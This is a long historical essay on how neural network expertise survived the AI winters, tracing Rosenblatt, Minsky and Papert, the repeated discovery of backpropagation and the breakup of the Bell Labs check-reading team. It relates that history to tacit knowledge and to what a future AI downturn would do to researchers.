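# How neural network expertise survived the AI winter, and what a modern downturn would do to AI researchers

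## Neural networks, AI winters and the knowledge practitioners hold

Neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples, and nearly all of today's prominent AI systems are neural networks. Twice before 2012, most funders and students turned away from neural network research, but a small number of people kept training networks. When large collections of data and cheap, fast chips became available, those people already knew how to use them, and the field restarted within a few years.

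Their story is relevant to a future slowdown in AI. Capabilities could stop improving much (a plateau), investors' money could run out, or development could be paused by agreement. How soon fast progress could then resume (a restart) depends partly on what happens in the meantime to the people who know how to build these systems.

### How a network learns, and how training fails quietly

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, usually in layers that each feed the next. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes on a new number. The network physicist John Hopfield described in 1982 had 30 units and 435 connections, and a version with 100 units was too large for his computer to handle. Today's language models can have more than a trillion adjustable numbers,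 according to the Nobel Prize's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024).

The program learns those numbers, the weights, through training, which usually starts from random values. It takes an example that comes with the right answer, produces an output, and computes the loss, a single number for how far the output is from that answer. Backpropagation then works out how much each weight contributed to the error, so that the program can adjust all of them. A weight *w* becomes *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss, ∂*L*/∂*w* is how fast the loss changes as that weight changes, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The cycle repeats thousands or millions of times. A person has to choose the learning rate, along with the number of layers, the range of the starting weights and the form of the data.

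A mistake in an ordinary program often makes it crash, but a neural network with a bad setting will usually train anyway and work a bit worse than it should, as the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy warned in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019).

Large training runs can go wrong unnoticed in the same way. Training BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, took three and a half months on 384 graphics chips. At one point the weights on different chips no longer matched, which made the saved versions of the model invalid, but the loss curve still looked normal. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Training with Confidence* that the team took ten days to notice the fault and four more to diagnose and fix it.

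A falling loss shows only that the network is fitting whatever data it receives. The loss will still fall if the data has the wrong labels, or if the model that users get differs from the one that came out of training. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checking system that Amazon built for this reason. In September and October 2026, Wen, Wang and colleagues tried five models on three training frameworks, the software packages that run the training, and found 61 problems, of which 32 were silent. *torchtest2* (2026) also reports silent bugs in a much smaller sample. Of 28 reported bugs, 13 produced an error message, nine were silent and six turned out to be questions. Six of the nine silent bugs were in the code around the network, where a test of the network itself cannot detect them.

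A practitioner needs a sense of what a healthy run looks like, and some of that sense can be built into software. When the Amazon team traces a fault, it writes the check that needs the fewest resources to catch the fault again, and checks that pass human review join the next version of the system. This is codification, which means turning people's skill into text, software or default settings that a stranger can use. Much of what follows is about how far codification can go.

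### When the winters were

An AI winter is a period of sharply reduced funding for AI and interest in it. The phrase dates from 1984, in the middle of a boom, when the Yale professor Drew McDermott opened a conference panel by describing a worst case in which military projects fail, companies lose interest, and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else." McDermott said some people called this an AI winter, after the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating. The historian Thomas Haigh recounts this in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), a column in *Communications of the ACM*.

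AI is usually said to have had two winters. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, dates them to the mid-1970s through 1980 and the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. The first is closely associated with the Lighthill Report of 1973, a harsh review of AI for Britain's Science Research Council. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson writes in *Memories* (2023) that the report led to severe funding cuts in both Britain and the United States.

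Haigh thinks the 1970s winter never happened, at least for AI as a whole. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), he reports that SIGART, the AI group within the main American society of computer scientists, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, much faster than the society as a whole. He also doubts that Lighthill's report was so influential. He thinks the council wanted grounds to withdraw money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. American AI had a different problem. In 1973 Congress barred ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, from funding work without a direct military use. The rule grew out of the Vietnam War and covered far more than AI.

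Both sides may be partly right. These numbers make a general winter in the 1970s look unlikely. However, society membership is a poor measure of grants, even if it reflects interest fairly well, and Haigh allows that the few elite laboratories that depended on Pentagon contracts may have suffered in that decade. Their researchers were also the people most likely to write the memoirs.

Haigh considers the real winter to be a two-decade slump that began in the late 1980s. The boom before it was based on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and it ended when companies found these too costly to maintain. Conference attendance fell from 1986. By 2010, English-language texts mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. This evidence is largely about the label "artificial intelligence", though. Businesses kept using rule-based programs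 under other names, much as McDermott had predicted, and in South Korea AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

Neural networks also had low periods. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book showing that a network with a single layer of weights can recognise only a limited range of patterns. Adding layers removes this limit, but researchers needed a way to adjust weights deep inside the network. Backpropagation, which does this, became widely known only in 1986. Between those years, neural networks nearly disappeared from computer science teaching. The most widely adopted AI textbook of the period never mentioned them, and a rival textbook published in 1983 dismissed them in two sentences. AI as a field was growing quickly at the time.

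The positions of neural networks and AI then reversed. In *Between the Booms* (2024), Haigh, who studied at Manchester in the early 1990s, recalls that neural networks were a new and exciting subject by the middle of that decade, when AI was well into its own winter. The excitement did not last, and neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s.

| Period | AI as a whole, usual account | AI as a whole, Haigh | Neural networks |
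|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 to early 1980s | Winter from the mid-1970s to 1980 | Steady growth | Low |
| Early to late 1980s | Boom | Boom | Revival |
| Late 1980s to mid-1990s | Winter | Slump begins | Active |
| Late 1990s to about 2010 | Gradual recovery | Slump continues | Low |

### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, introduced the term "tacit knowledge" for skill that people cannot put into words. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His stock example is riding a bicycle. A rider keeps her balance through many small movements that she doesn't notice, and she would wobble if she concentrated on them. Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962) applies this to teaching. An instructor can give directions, but the pupil has to work out how to follow them, and in doing so discovers something the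 instructor could not say. Medical students, for example, learn lists of symptoms from books but learn to recognise a disease at the bedside.

Polanyi thought that all knowledge rests on tacit knowledge. For the history of a technology, it is enough to define tacit knowledge as skill that people use but have not written down, and that others learn mainly by working with them. Some of this skill may be impossible to write down, like balancing on a bicycle. Other skills could in principle be preserved by writing them down, but nobody has noticed that they matter or had a reason to explain them.

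In *The TEA Set*, the British sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied how such skill moved from one laboratory to another. He followed the TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at ordinary atmospheric pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. It was a good subject because it was cheap and small, and it was easy to tell whether it worked by whether it fired. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members and later visited the five North American laboratories where the technique had come from.

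Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded learned by visiting and telephoning places with a working laser, or by exchanging staff. Four of the twelve links he traced involved people moving for a long period. Go-betweens did not help unless they had built a laser themselves. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one.

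Part of the reason was that the experts did not know which details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise, and another laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. But a British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins gave another example decades later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). People working from the circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to fire. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen the frame that raised the capacitor close to the electrode, and they copied it.

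Collins's laser study proves less about tacit knowledge than its fame might suggest. Some of the gaps in the literature were deliberate, since scientists admitted to publishing enough to claim priority but too little for a rival to copy. The length of an electrical lead is also easy to write down once somebody knows that it matters. Collins warned that a new experimental field probably suited his argument unusually well, and that he could not rule out somebody building the laser from print. By the time he wrote, one journal had published an article with scale drawings and part numbers, but an American laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning the authors.

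Despite these doubts, the written record of a young technique is a poor substitute for contact with people who have made it work, whatever the reason for the gaps in that record. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) describes Russian measurements on sapphire crystals that Western groups could not repeat for about twenty years, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge. Collins also notes that researchers have reported the influence of tacit knowledge in fields as different as veterinary surgery and nuclear weapons.

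### What holds expertise, and how it goes

A carrier of expertise is anything that holds know-how over time. Collins concluded from his study of lasers that knowledge cannot be separated from the scientist who carries it. AI laboratories, however, spread their knowledge over several kinds of carrier, each of which fails in a different way.

- A person can change jobs, retire, die or forget.
- A team has abilities that no member has alone, such as knowing whose judgement to trust when a run misbehaves. This matters most in frontier training, the training of the largest and most capable models, which takes very large computing clusters and coordinated teams. When the team goes, the ability can go with it.
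- A document lasts, but it holds only what its author knew to be important and was willing to share. It can also describe equipment that nobody uses any more.
- A code library works without its authors until the software around it changes. Training code depends on packages that different teams revise on their own schedules, and a package older than the code expects can alter results without an error message, as Wen and colleagues point out.
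- A working product gives people a reason to keep practising, and it lasts as long as somebody pays for its upkeep. By 1989 the computer maker DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems, according to Haigh, and few companies could afford that.
- A trained AI model is a file that costs little to copy. It holds the result of training and usually no full record of how the team got there. Newer models also do some of the expert's work: at Amazon an AI coding agent runs the checks and proposes causes for faults, while a human reviewer approves its plans and confirms each problem. An owner can withdraw such a model, or find it too expensive to run.

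Dispersal is the loss of a field's working expertise. It happens when people leave the field, when teams break up (even if every member finds another job in AI), or when skills go unused because researchers keep their jobs but go years without training a large model. A headcount detects only the departures. It can also miss a slower loss, in which fewer new people learn what the experts know. Haigh found no sign that established AI professors left in large numbers after the bust of the late 1980s, but grants became harder to get, which meant fewer openings for graduate students and junior researchers.

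Overhang is the term for inputs that accumulate unused and that researchers can draw on quickly when work resumes. Through the second low period of neural networks, chips became faster and data more plentiful whether or not anybody trained a network on them, and published ideas remained available. An expert with no funding takes another job, and it is unclear whether skill also keeps or decays with disuse. The TEA laser is a reason to doubt that skill keeps well on paper. It doesn't measure how fast skill fades in people who stop practising, because Collins studied laboratories that were learning a technique, not laboratories that had given one up.

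## Who kept neural network research going after 1969

### The perceptron and its limits

The first wave of neural network research centred on the perceptron, a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s with money from the US Office of Naval Research. Its best-known version took in images through a grid of 400 light sensors. Fixed connections linked the sensors to 512 "association units", each connected to up to 40 sensors. Connections with adjustable weights linked those units to eight outputs. Rosenblatt showed that if some setting of the weights could perform a task, the machine would find such a setting after a finite number of corrections.

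No such setting exists for some tasks. One is "exclusive or", in which a unit should switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Suppose the unit switches on if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > θ, where each input *x* is 0 or 1 and θ is a threshold. To switch on for either input alone, the unit needs *w*₁ > θ and *w*₂ > θ, and to stay off when both inputs are off, it needs θ ≥ 0. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ > θ, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on. A "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It switches on only when both inputs are on, and then sends the output a strong negative signal.

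Researchers knew this by 1961. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, interviewed many of the people involved and found that Rosenblatt himself had listed the perceptron's weaknesses in print in 1962. But the field lacked a rule for training the weights that lead into hidden units.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, at MIT, began a mathematical study of these weaknesses around 1963 and published it in 1969 as *Perceptrons*. They asked how many points of the picture a single association unit must see. If a perceptron works by combining small local observations, this number should stay the same as the picture grows. They proved that for two simple questions the number grows too. To tell whether the number of dark points is odd or even, at least one unit must see the whole picture. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, units would have to see many hundreds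 of points each in a picture of 100 by 100, and more in a larger one. An ordinary computer program answers both easily.

Minsky and Papert's proofs do not cover machines with more than one layer of adjustable weights. They offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" for those machines, and called for research to confirm or reject it. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people can't see at a glance whether a large number of dots is odd or even either, and that perceptron researchers had always regarded the single-layer machine as a first step. Most readers still took the book as a verdict on all neural networks. Papert later complained about this reading, and in Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?* he likens the standard history, in which he has a role, to a fairy tale.

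### The experts left before the book came out

Two of the three main American groups had stopped working on neural networks about three years before the publication of *Perceptrons*, which is usually said to have killed the field.

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had built its own learning machines and spent years looking for a way to train networks with several layers. Widrow told Olazaran, roughly, "We tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded." Around 1965 the group moved to adaptive filters, which adjust themselves to clean up a signal. These filters used the training rule that Widrow had devised with his student Marcian Hoff in 1959, and they were a great success. The rule went into antennas, echo cancellers and even the cheapest modems, each of which contained what Widrow called a neural net with one neuron. Engineers who had no interest in neural networks thus kept one piece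 of neural network knowledge in use for twenty years.

Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) met the same obstacle. As its funding ran out, the group hired one of Minsky's former students to teach it the programming language LISP, then won ARPA money for a mobile robot, Shakey. The robot used symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules to symbols. *The SRI Artificial Intelligence Center* (Nilsson, 1984) describes how the group grew into a major AI centre from which more than a hundred research professionals "graduated". The team stayed together and prospered, but it stopped training neural networks.

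Rosenblatt continued his neural network research at Cornell until he died in a boating accident in 1971. He was building a perceptron called Tobermory that was meant to see, hear and speak. An official at the Office of Naval Research recalled that the office could offer him grants of $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could offer millions, and that Rosenblatt had failed to raise larger sums well before *Perceptrons* was published. A Cornell colleague blamed his funding problems on an early version of the military-use rule, which applied to the Pentagon's 1970 budget.

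Olazaran argues that the evidence did not compel researchers to abandon neural networks, and that symbolic AI won because it had stronger support, above all from ARPA and the digital computer. He later added that the official history of the debate arose from symbolic AI researchers' need to justify their position. His explanation for symbolic AI's victory seems only half right. The people he interviewed said they were stuck as well as short of money, and a working rule for training several layers would probably have kept some of them in the field. His account is more convincing about the years after 1969, when hardly anyone returned to it. *Perceptrons* probably did the most damage to recruitment. Minsky boasted in 1981 that the book had put a stop to papers on perceptrons and left students nothing to do.

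It is harder to say how complete the dispersal was, because Olazaran traced three large projects, whereas Minsky and Papert thought as many as a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons.

### Homes outside computer science

Through the 1970s, neural network research continued mainly in psychology, brain science, mathematics and engineering. In the United States, the psychologist James Anderson modelled memories that can be recalled from a fragment. Teuvo Kohonen, an engineer in Helsinki, and David Willshaw in Britain worked on the same problem. Willshaw and Christoph von der Malsburg also modelled how nerve fibres from one sheet of cells find their proper places on another, and in 1982 Kohonen turned this idea into a way for networks to learn without being given the right answers. The mathematician Stephen Grossberg, who taught at MIT until 1975, also studied such learning. He remembered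 "intellectual indifference and political hostility" from Minsky and Papert. In Japan, Shun-ichi Amari worked on the mathematics of networks at the University of Tokyo, and Kunihiko Fukushima built models of vision at the laboratories of NHK, the public broadcaster.

Olazaran names a dozen researchers active in that decade, and none of them came from the three big American projects. The first generation of machine builders therefore did little to keep the field going. The people who sustained it had other reasons to care about networks, usually an interest in the brain, and their employers did not judge them by the standards of AI.

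Haigh's account in Communications of the ACM supports this. After computer scientists dropped neural networks, a separate community in engineering schools was still working on pattern recognition and did not need AI researchers' approval. At Manchester in the 1990s, the neural network specialists in the AI group still had backgrounds in electrical engineering and physics.

Geoffrey Hinton is a partial exception, since he trained in AI. He began graduate work at Edinburgh in 1972, and he recalls in Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth* that people thought he was "completely crazy" to work on neural nets. His supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, was interested in brain-like memory and had also supervised Willshaw. Hinton then dropped out of academia for a time. According to the Golden Goose Award, an American prize for publicly funded research, a programme at the University of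 California, San Diego, rejected him, then rang with an offer within two hours of his accepting a post elsewhere. With so few people involved, losing one of them to another career could have mattered a great deal.

Neural network researchers in the 1970s were scattered across departments, and Anderson thought they "were really doing the same thing, but they didn't know it". Few of them were trying to train layered networks for practical tasks, so the problem Widrow had failed to solve got little attention.

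### Backpropagation, found several times

The solution to Widrow's problem was backpropagation. Rosenblatt had used the term in 1962 for the idea of passing errors back from the outputs, but he had no theory of how to do it well. The calculation gives each hidden unit *j* a share of the blame, δ*ⱼ*, from the errors of the units *k* that it feeds:

δ*ⱼ* = *f*′*ⱼ* · Σ*ₖ* *w*ⱼ*ₖ* δ*ₖ*

Here *w*ⱼ*ₖ* is the weight from *j* to *k*, and *f*′*ⱼ* is how sharply unit *j* responds to a small change in its input. The units of the 1960s were either fully on or fully off, so a small change usually had no effect. This meant *f*′ was zero and no blame could pass back. Replacing the abrupt switch with a smooth S-shaped curve solves this problem. Widrow later wrote that the idea never occurred to early researchers because they dealt almost exclusively with abrupt units.

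Several people arrived at this method or its core separately.

| Who | When | What they had | Known link to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control engineers | Late 1950s to 1969 | Similar backward calculations for controlling machines | None to neural networks at the time |
| Seppo Linnainmaa, Helsinki | 1970 | An efficient backward method for derivatives, used to study rounding errors | None to neural networks at the time |
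| Paul Werbos, Harvard | About 1971 to 1974 | The full method, applied to political forecasting | Cited control theory |
| David Parker, United States | About 1982 to 1985 | The method for neural networks | Apparently independent |
| Yann LeCun, France | 1985 | A similar method for neural networks | Apparently independent; later pointed to control theory |
| David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams | About 1982 to 1986 | The method, with demonstrations | Rumelhart said they learned of Parker, LeCun and Werbos afterwards |

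One reading is that knowledge did not spread. Werbos told Olazaran that he took his idea to Minsky around 1970 and presented it as a way around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*. Minsky also remembered the idea, and considered it trivial and impractical. Harvard would not award a doctorate for the neural network version, so Werbos applied the method to forecasting nationalism, a subject that the political scientist Karl Deutsch had suggested. Anyone could read the resulting thesis, but neural network researchers had no reason to. Even researchers in the field had trouble finding each other. LeCun learned of Hinton partly through a paper which, he says in Communications of the ACM, used coded language to get around the taboo on neural nets.

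The same history may also suggest that lost ideas can be rediscovered with little money. Three groups of researchers reached the method within about four years, without large budgets. Papert remarked that the experiments published in 1986 were small enough to run on a home computer, and that anybody could have done them in the 1960s without much funding.

These discoveries may not have been fully independent. Werbos believes his idea spread by word of mouth. In 1981 he asked Charles Smith, a mathematician he was working under, to support a project on it, but Smith turned him down. Smith then moved to a foundation that helped fund Rumelhart's group. Rumelhart firmly denied having heard of Werbos before publishing, and Olazaran leaves the matter open. Even if the idea did reach Rumelhart's group through Smith, that would not explain Parker's or LeCun's work.

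Rediscovering backpropagation seems to have been easy once people were looking for it and had given up units with all-or-nothing outputs. The delay was the larger loss, since a usable method existed by 1974 and hardly anyone was looking until the early 1980s. Rediscovery may have been harder than this suggests, because Widrow's able group searched for years and missed the method while control engineers were using similar mathematics.

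Backpropagation was also relatively easy to recover, because it is a few lines of mathematics that a stranger can check. Its history is therefore little evidence of how fast people recover tacit skill, such as a sense for when a training run has gone wrong. Nobody can count the ideas that were lost in the 1970s and never found again.

### The San Diego group and its money

In 1979 Hinton and Anderson organised a small meeting near San Diego for people who had been working on networks in isolation. The group that formed there over the next few years included Hinton and Anderson, who had kept working on networks through the 1970s, and Rumelhart and James McClelland, psychologists who had become dissatisfied with symbolic models. Those models could not explain, for example, how a word helps a reader recognise its letters. Rumelhart had taught *Perceptrons* to students a decade earlier and chosen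 the symbolic side. About once a year from 1981 to 1984, members met with a few outsiders in what one participant, Jerome Feldman, called "a small kind of revolutionary cell".

The Sloan Foundation paid for the programme that brought Hinton to San Diego, according to the Golden Goose Award, and the National Science Foundation supported Rumelhart's and McClelland's early models. The Office of Naval Research, which had earlier funded Rosenblatt, also contributed money.

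According to a popular story, neural network research might have died without one telephone call. Slashdot's *The Believers* (2015) repeats the Chronicle of Higher Education's account that a stranger from the "System Development Corporation" called Hinton one night in the 1980s and offered to fund research that either wouldn't work or wouldn't work for a long time. Hinton received $350,000.

The stranger was Charles Smith, whose employer was actually called the System Development Foundation. The foundation was the main owner of the System Development Corporation, a software company that had grown out of the RAND Corporation, a think tank. According to Stanford University Libraries' *System Development Foundation (Palo Alto, Calif.) Records*, it sold control of the company to the computer maker Burroughs in December 1980 and had to give the proceeds away. Smith ran the foundation's grants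 from 1981. It favoured important projects that other funders were unlikely to support, which fits the offer Hinton remembered, although outside experts reviewed each proposal. Smith was certainly seeking out such work. In January 1982 the Salk Institute (1982) thanked him for a visit and for his discussions with Francis Crick about computational models of the brain, and enclosed a proposal.

The call is plausible, but it is implausible that it saved the field, because the San Diego researchers had other funders and Kohonen, Amari and Fukushima were working on other continents. The grant probably mattered most because it paid for work that ordinary reviewers might have rejected.

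The group published its two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing* in 1986, the same year Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described backpropagation in *Nature*. Hinton was going to co-edit the volumes but withdrew to work on a different kind of network, a decision he later called a big mistake. The volumes set out the equations and the case for using them, and became most newcomers' introduction to neural networks. They were the first large work since the 1960s to codify the field's knowledge. By the late 1980s Rumelhart had moved to Stanford, McClelland to Carnegie Mellon and Hinton to Toronto.

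## How the field shrank again, 1990s to 2003

The revival that began in 1986 lasted about ten years. By the late 1990s most researchers in machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data, had given up on neural networks. This time neural networks lost to other learning methods, and symbolic AI had little to do with it. The most successful of these methods came from a laboratory that was also getting some of the best neural network results.

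### A rival that needed less skill

The support vector machine (SVM), which appeared in 1992, sorts examples into two kinds, such as pictures of threes and pictures of eights. It looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. When no straight boundary separates them, the program compares pictures using a fixed measure of similarity, called a kernel, which lets it draw a curved one. It then classifies a new picture by its similarity to certain training examples. The user chooses a kernel and a setting or two, and the same data always give the same answer. A beginner could get good results without knowing how to pick starting weights, a learning rate or a number of layers.

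In his 2012 lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton describes the SVM as a clever reincarnation of the perceptron, because it learns only one layer of weights. He concedes that SVMs worked well, took less expertise than neural networks and had a much better theory.

That theory relied on a property called convexity. The loss of an SVM is shaped like a bowl, so any route downhill ends at the same lowest point. The loss of a network with several layers has many dips, and training may settle in a poor one. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *La revanche des neurones*, interviewed three French researchers who took part in the later revival. One remembered SVM supporters objecting for years that neural networks weren't convex and were "juste un tour de main", just a knack. They meant it as an insult, but getting good results from a network did take a skill that the published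 theory didn't contain.

LeCun told Tom Mitchell, on the podcast *Machine Learning*, that neural networks already performed very well and that researchers were wrong to dismiss a method because their theory didn't cover it. He was right about the networks' performance on handwriting, where he had plenty of data, but most computer vision datasets held only a few thousand images. A network would learn those images perfectly and then do badly on new ones. LeCun himself says, in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, that networks performed well below classical vision systems on such datasets.

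Hinton said in his lecture that, for tasks like vision and speech, computers were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. He added that people usually set the starting weights too low. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the weights at every layer. If each layer cuts the signal to a quarter, only about a thousandth of it is left after five layers, and the earliest layers hardly learn. Faster chips alone would not have fixed this last problem, because it came from a lack of know-how.

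Most people who switched to SVMs were probably making a sensible choice given the data and computers of the time, but it was harder to judge how long it would remain sensible. In 1995 Larry Jackel, who led the neural network group at AT&T's Bell Labs, made a bet with his colleague Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of SVMs. Jackel bet that by 2000 there would be a theory of why big networks worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks, and Hinton points out that both men were wrong.

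### Measuring the decline

The most quoted sign of the decline is a remark made by the organisers of the NIPS conference in 2000, reported second-hand in 2003 by Simard, Steinkraus and Platt in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*. The organisers said that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. Titles that mentioned SVMs, Bayesian networks (which model how probable one thing is given others) or variational methods (which approximate difficult probability calculations) did better. Neural network researchers might have expected a friendlier reception at NIPS, which stands for Neural Information Processing Systems.

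Simard and colleagues don't say how strong the correlation was. NIPS accepted 152 papers in 2000, according to Paper Copilot's *NIPS 2000 Venue Overview*, so a few dozen titles could have produced it. The correlation also can't show whether reviewers disliked the subject or the papers about it were weaker. But the remark would have mattered even if it was based on little data, because it gave anyone who heard it a reason to change their title or topic.

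Publication data seem to contradict this story. Cardon and colleagues searched the Web of Science, a large index of academic papers, for work on neural networks and on symbolic AI, and compared how many papers from each set other researchers cited in each period. By this measure, neural networks overtook symbolic AI in the mid-1990s and became clearly dominant. Yet the same study describes 1995 to 2007 as a time when institutional support was rare and conferences refused neural network papers. One interviewee called it a "colossal" winter.

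The search terms explain much of the conflict. *Neurons spike back* (2018), the English summary of the study, lists them in full. The neural network search included "artificial neural network", "deep learning", "perceptron", "backprop", "Boltzmann machine" and several other types of network. The symbolic search included terms such as "expert system", "knowledge representation", "theorem prover" and "Prolog", a programming language. Neither search included support vector machines, so the comparison leaves out the rival that was winning. The comparison is also a ratio, which rises when symbolic AI shrinks, and the market for expert systems had just collapsed.

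The search also missed some relevant work, because the phrase "neural network" was not enough by itself to bring a paper into the count. The totals, 106,278 papers on neural networks and 65,522 on symbolic AI, run to February 2018, so they include the boom after 2012 and don't show how big the field was in 2000. The data do make it very unlikely that neural network research almost stopped, though they are compatible with a sharp loss of standing within machine learning.

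Conference attendance is a third measure, though it covers AI as a whole. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that attendance at AI conferences fell after 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999, and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. By then the community had spread from two general conferences to about a dozen specialised ones. Neural network researchers had held NIPS since 1987 and often preferred it to the AI meetings, so the fall is weak evidence of how many of them there were.

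Haigh's account is more useful for understanding how a field loses people. As far as he could tell, established professors mostly stayed, and the grant shortage mainly affected students and postdocs. A professor with a permanent job can lose a grant and keep working on a small scale, but a student who might have joined that professor has to go where there is funding.

Something similar seems to have happened in neural networks, although money was only part of it. Yoshua Bengio, who ran a laboratory in Montreal, recalls in Deep Dojo's collection that he "had to twist my students' arms" to get them to work on neural nets. They were afraid that conferences would reject their papers, which happened quite often. Their caution made sense, because a student with no accepted papers would have struggled to start the kind of career Bengio already had.

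### The Bell Labs check reader

Jackel's group had the most successful neural network product of the 1990s, but its members still scattered. *Bell Labs and the 'neural' network, 1986–1996* (Law, 2023) traces the group's early history. Jackel and Richard Howard founded the Adaptive Systems Research Department in Holmdel, New Jersey, in 1984. AT&T wanted research it could sell. It had just given up its regional telephone companies in an antitrust settlement, and its assets had fallen from about $150 billion to about $34 billion.

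The US Postal Service supplied images of handwritten digits from envelopes. The department's first system, in 1988, misread 6 per cent of them, compared with an estimated 2.5 per cent for people. Law argues that talk of brain-like machines hid how much human work these systems required. Postal workers collected and sorted the images and corrected the system's errors.

LeCun came to Bell Labs in October 1988 from Hinton's laboratory in Toronto, bringing the code for a convolutional network. Such a network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so it can detect a stroke anywhere in the image. Bell Labs gave him a powerful computer and about 7,000 handwritten digits, which he considered a huge dataset. He told Mitchell that within two months he had beaten every earlier result on those digits.

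Reading the amount on a check is harder than reading one digit, because handwritten characters run together without clear boundaries. LeCun, Bengio, Léon Bottou and Patrick Haffner built a system that tried many ways of cutting up the writing. The network scored each piece for how much it looked like each character. The system then arranged the options as a graph, a set of points joined by links, and searched for the path with the best total score. The team also worked out how to train all the stages together using images labeled only with the correct text, not the positions of the characters.

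NCR, AT&T's subsidiary for bank machines, built the technology into its commercial check readers in 1996. The software ran on a neural network simulator that LeCun and Bottou had started as students in France and described in *SN* (1988). Bottou and LeCun cite some estimates that the system came to process 10 to 20 per cent of all checks written in the United States.

### How the team came apart

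AT&T split itself up in the same year, spinning off its equipment business and most of Bell Labs as a new company, Lucent. NCR also became independent. The American Institute of Physics history *Bell Labs Innovations* notes that Lucent moved most of the development departments into its business divisions. AT&T kept some of the researchers for a new laboratory, AT&T Labs. The two companies competed for staff, and The Star-Ledger's *Talent leak drains AT&T think tank* (2004) reports that AT&T got the Bell Labs librarians even though Lucent kept the libraries.

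The check reader project broke up in much the same way. The engineers who had turned the research into products went to Lucent, and LeCun went to AT&T. NCR got the patents on convolutional networks. LeCun told Mitchell that nobody at NCR had any idea what a convolutional network was, and that another company now owned "a piece of our brain". He opened a bottle of champagne when the patents expired in 2007.

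Some members of the group left for other employers in the years around the split. Bengio had been a postdoc there. Vapnik later moved to NEC Labs, as Fridman notes in *Vladimir Vapnik*.

| Who or what | Part in the Bell Labs work | Where next |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Convolutional networks | AT&T Labs, then NEC in 2002 and New York University in 2003 |
| Léon Bottou | Simulator and check reader | AT&T Labs, on image compression with LeCun |
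| Yoshua Bengio | Training method for the check reader | Montreal, still on neural networks |
| Patrice Simard | Training networks to ignore small distortions | Microsoft Research by 2003, still on neural networks |
| Vladimir Vapnik | Support vector machines | AT&T, then NEC Labs |
| Development engineers | Products based on the research | Lucent |
| Patents | Legal rights to convolutional networks | NCR |

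Having a working product with paying customers did not protect the team. AT&T was reorganising its telephone business, and there is no sign that anyone there considered the effect on neural network research. The low standing of neural networks still made things worse. If they had been fashionable, AT&T might have paid for a new project to replace the old one, and LeCun might have wanted to start it.

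Researchers dispersed a second time when the internet boom ended. AT&T's research and development spending fell from $550 million in 1999 to $254 million in 2002, and in January 2002 AT&T Labs laid off about 200 scientists, nearly half its core research staff. Michael Kearns had run a separate AI group there, with about 15 people and a budget of at least $2 million a year. In a 2005 email to The Star-Ledger, he wrote that the decline of the industrial laboratories had "largely eradicated" New Jersey's prominence in AI.

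Kearns also thought that AI as a field was thriving. The talent had moved mostly to universities and was now geographically dispersed. But he pointed out that Bell Labs and AT&T had been willing to hire many people in a single area, whereas a university department that hires one AI researcher is much less likely to hire another the next year. So although most of the researchers found new jobs, no university was likely to rebuild a team of that size.

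### LeCun's six years away

LeCun became head of the Image Processing Research Department at AT&T Labs in 1996, according to his *Biographical Sketch*. When choosing a subject for his new group, he decided against neural networks and machine learning. Interest had shifted elsewhere, and he could no longer work on the project he was proudest of. He says he was depressed for a while. With Bottou and others, he developed DjVu, a format that compresses scanned pages for sending over the internet.

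Intel's *The Oral History of AI*, based on an interview with LeCun, says his break from neural network research lasted from 1996 to 2002. He left AT&T early in 2002, intending to restart that research, this time for computer vision. He spent 18 months at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, which was having its own difficulties, and became a professor at New York University in 2003.

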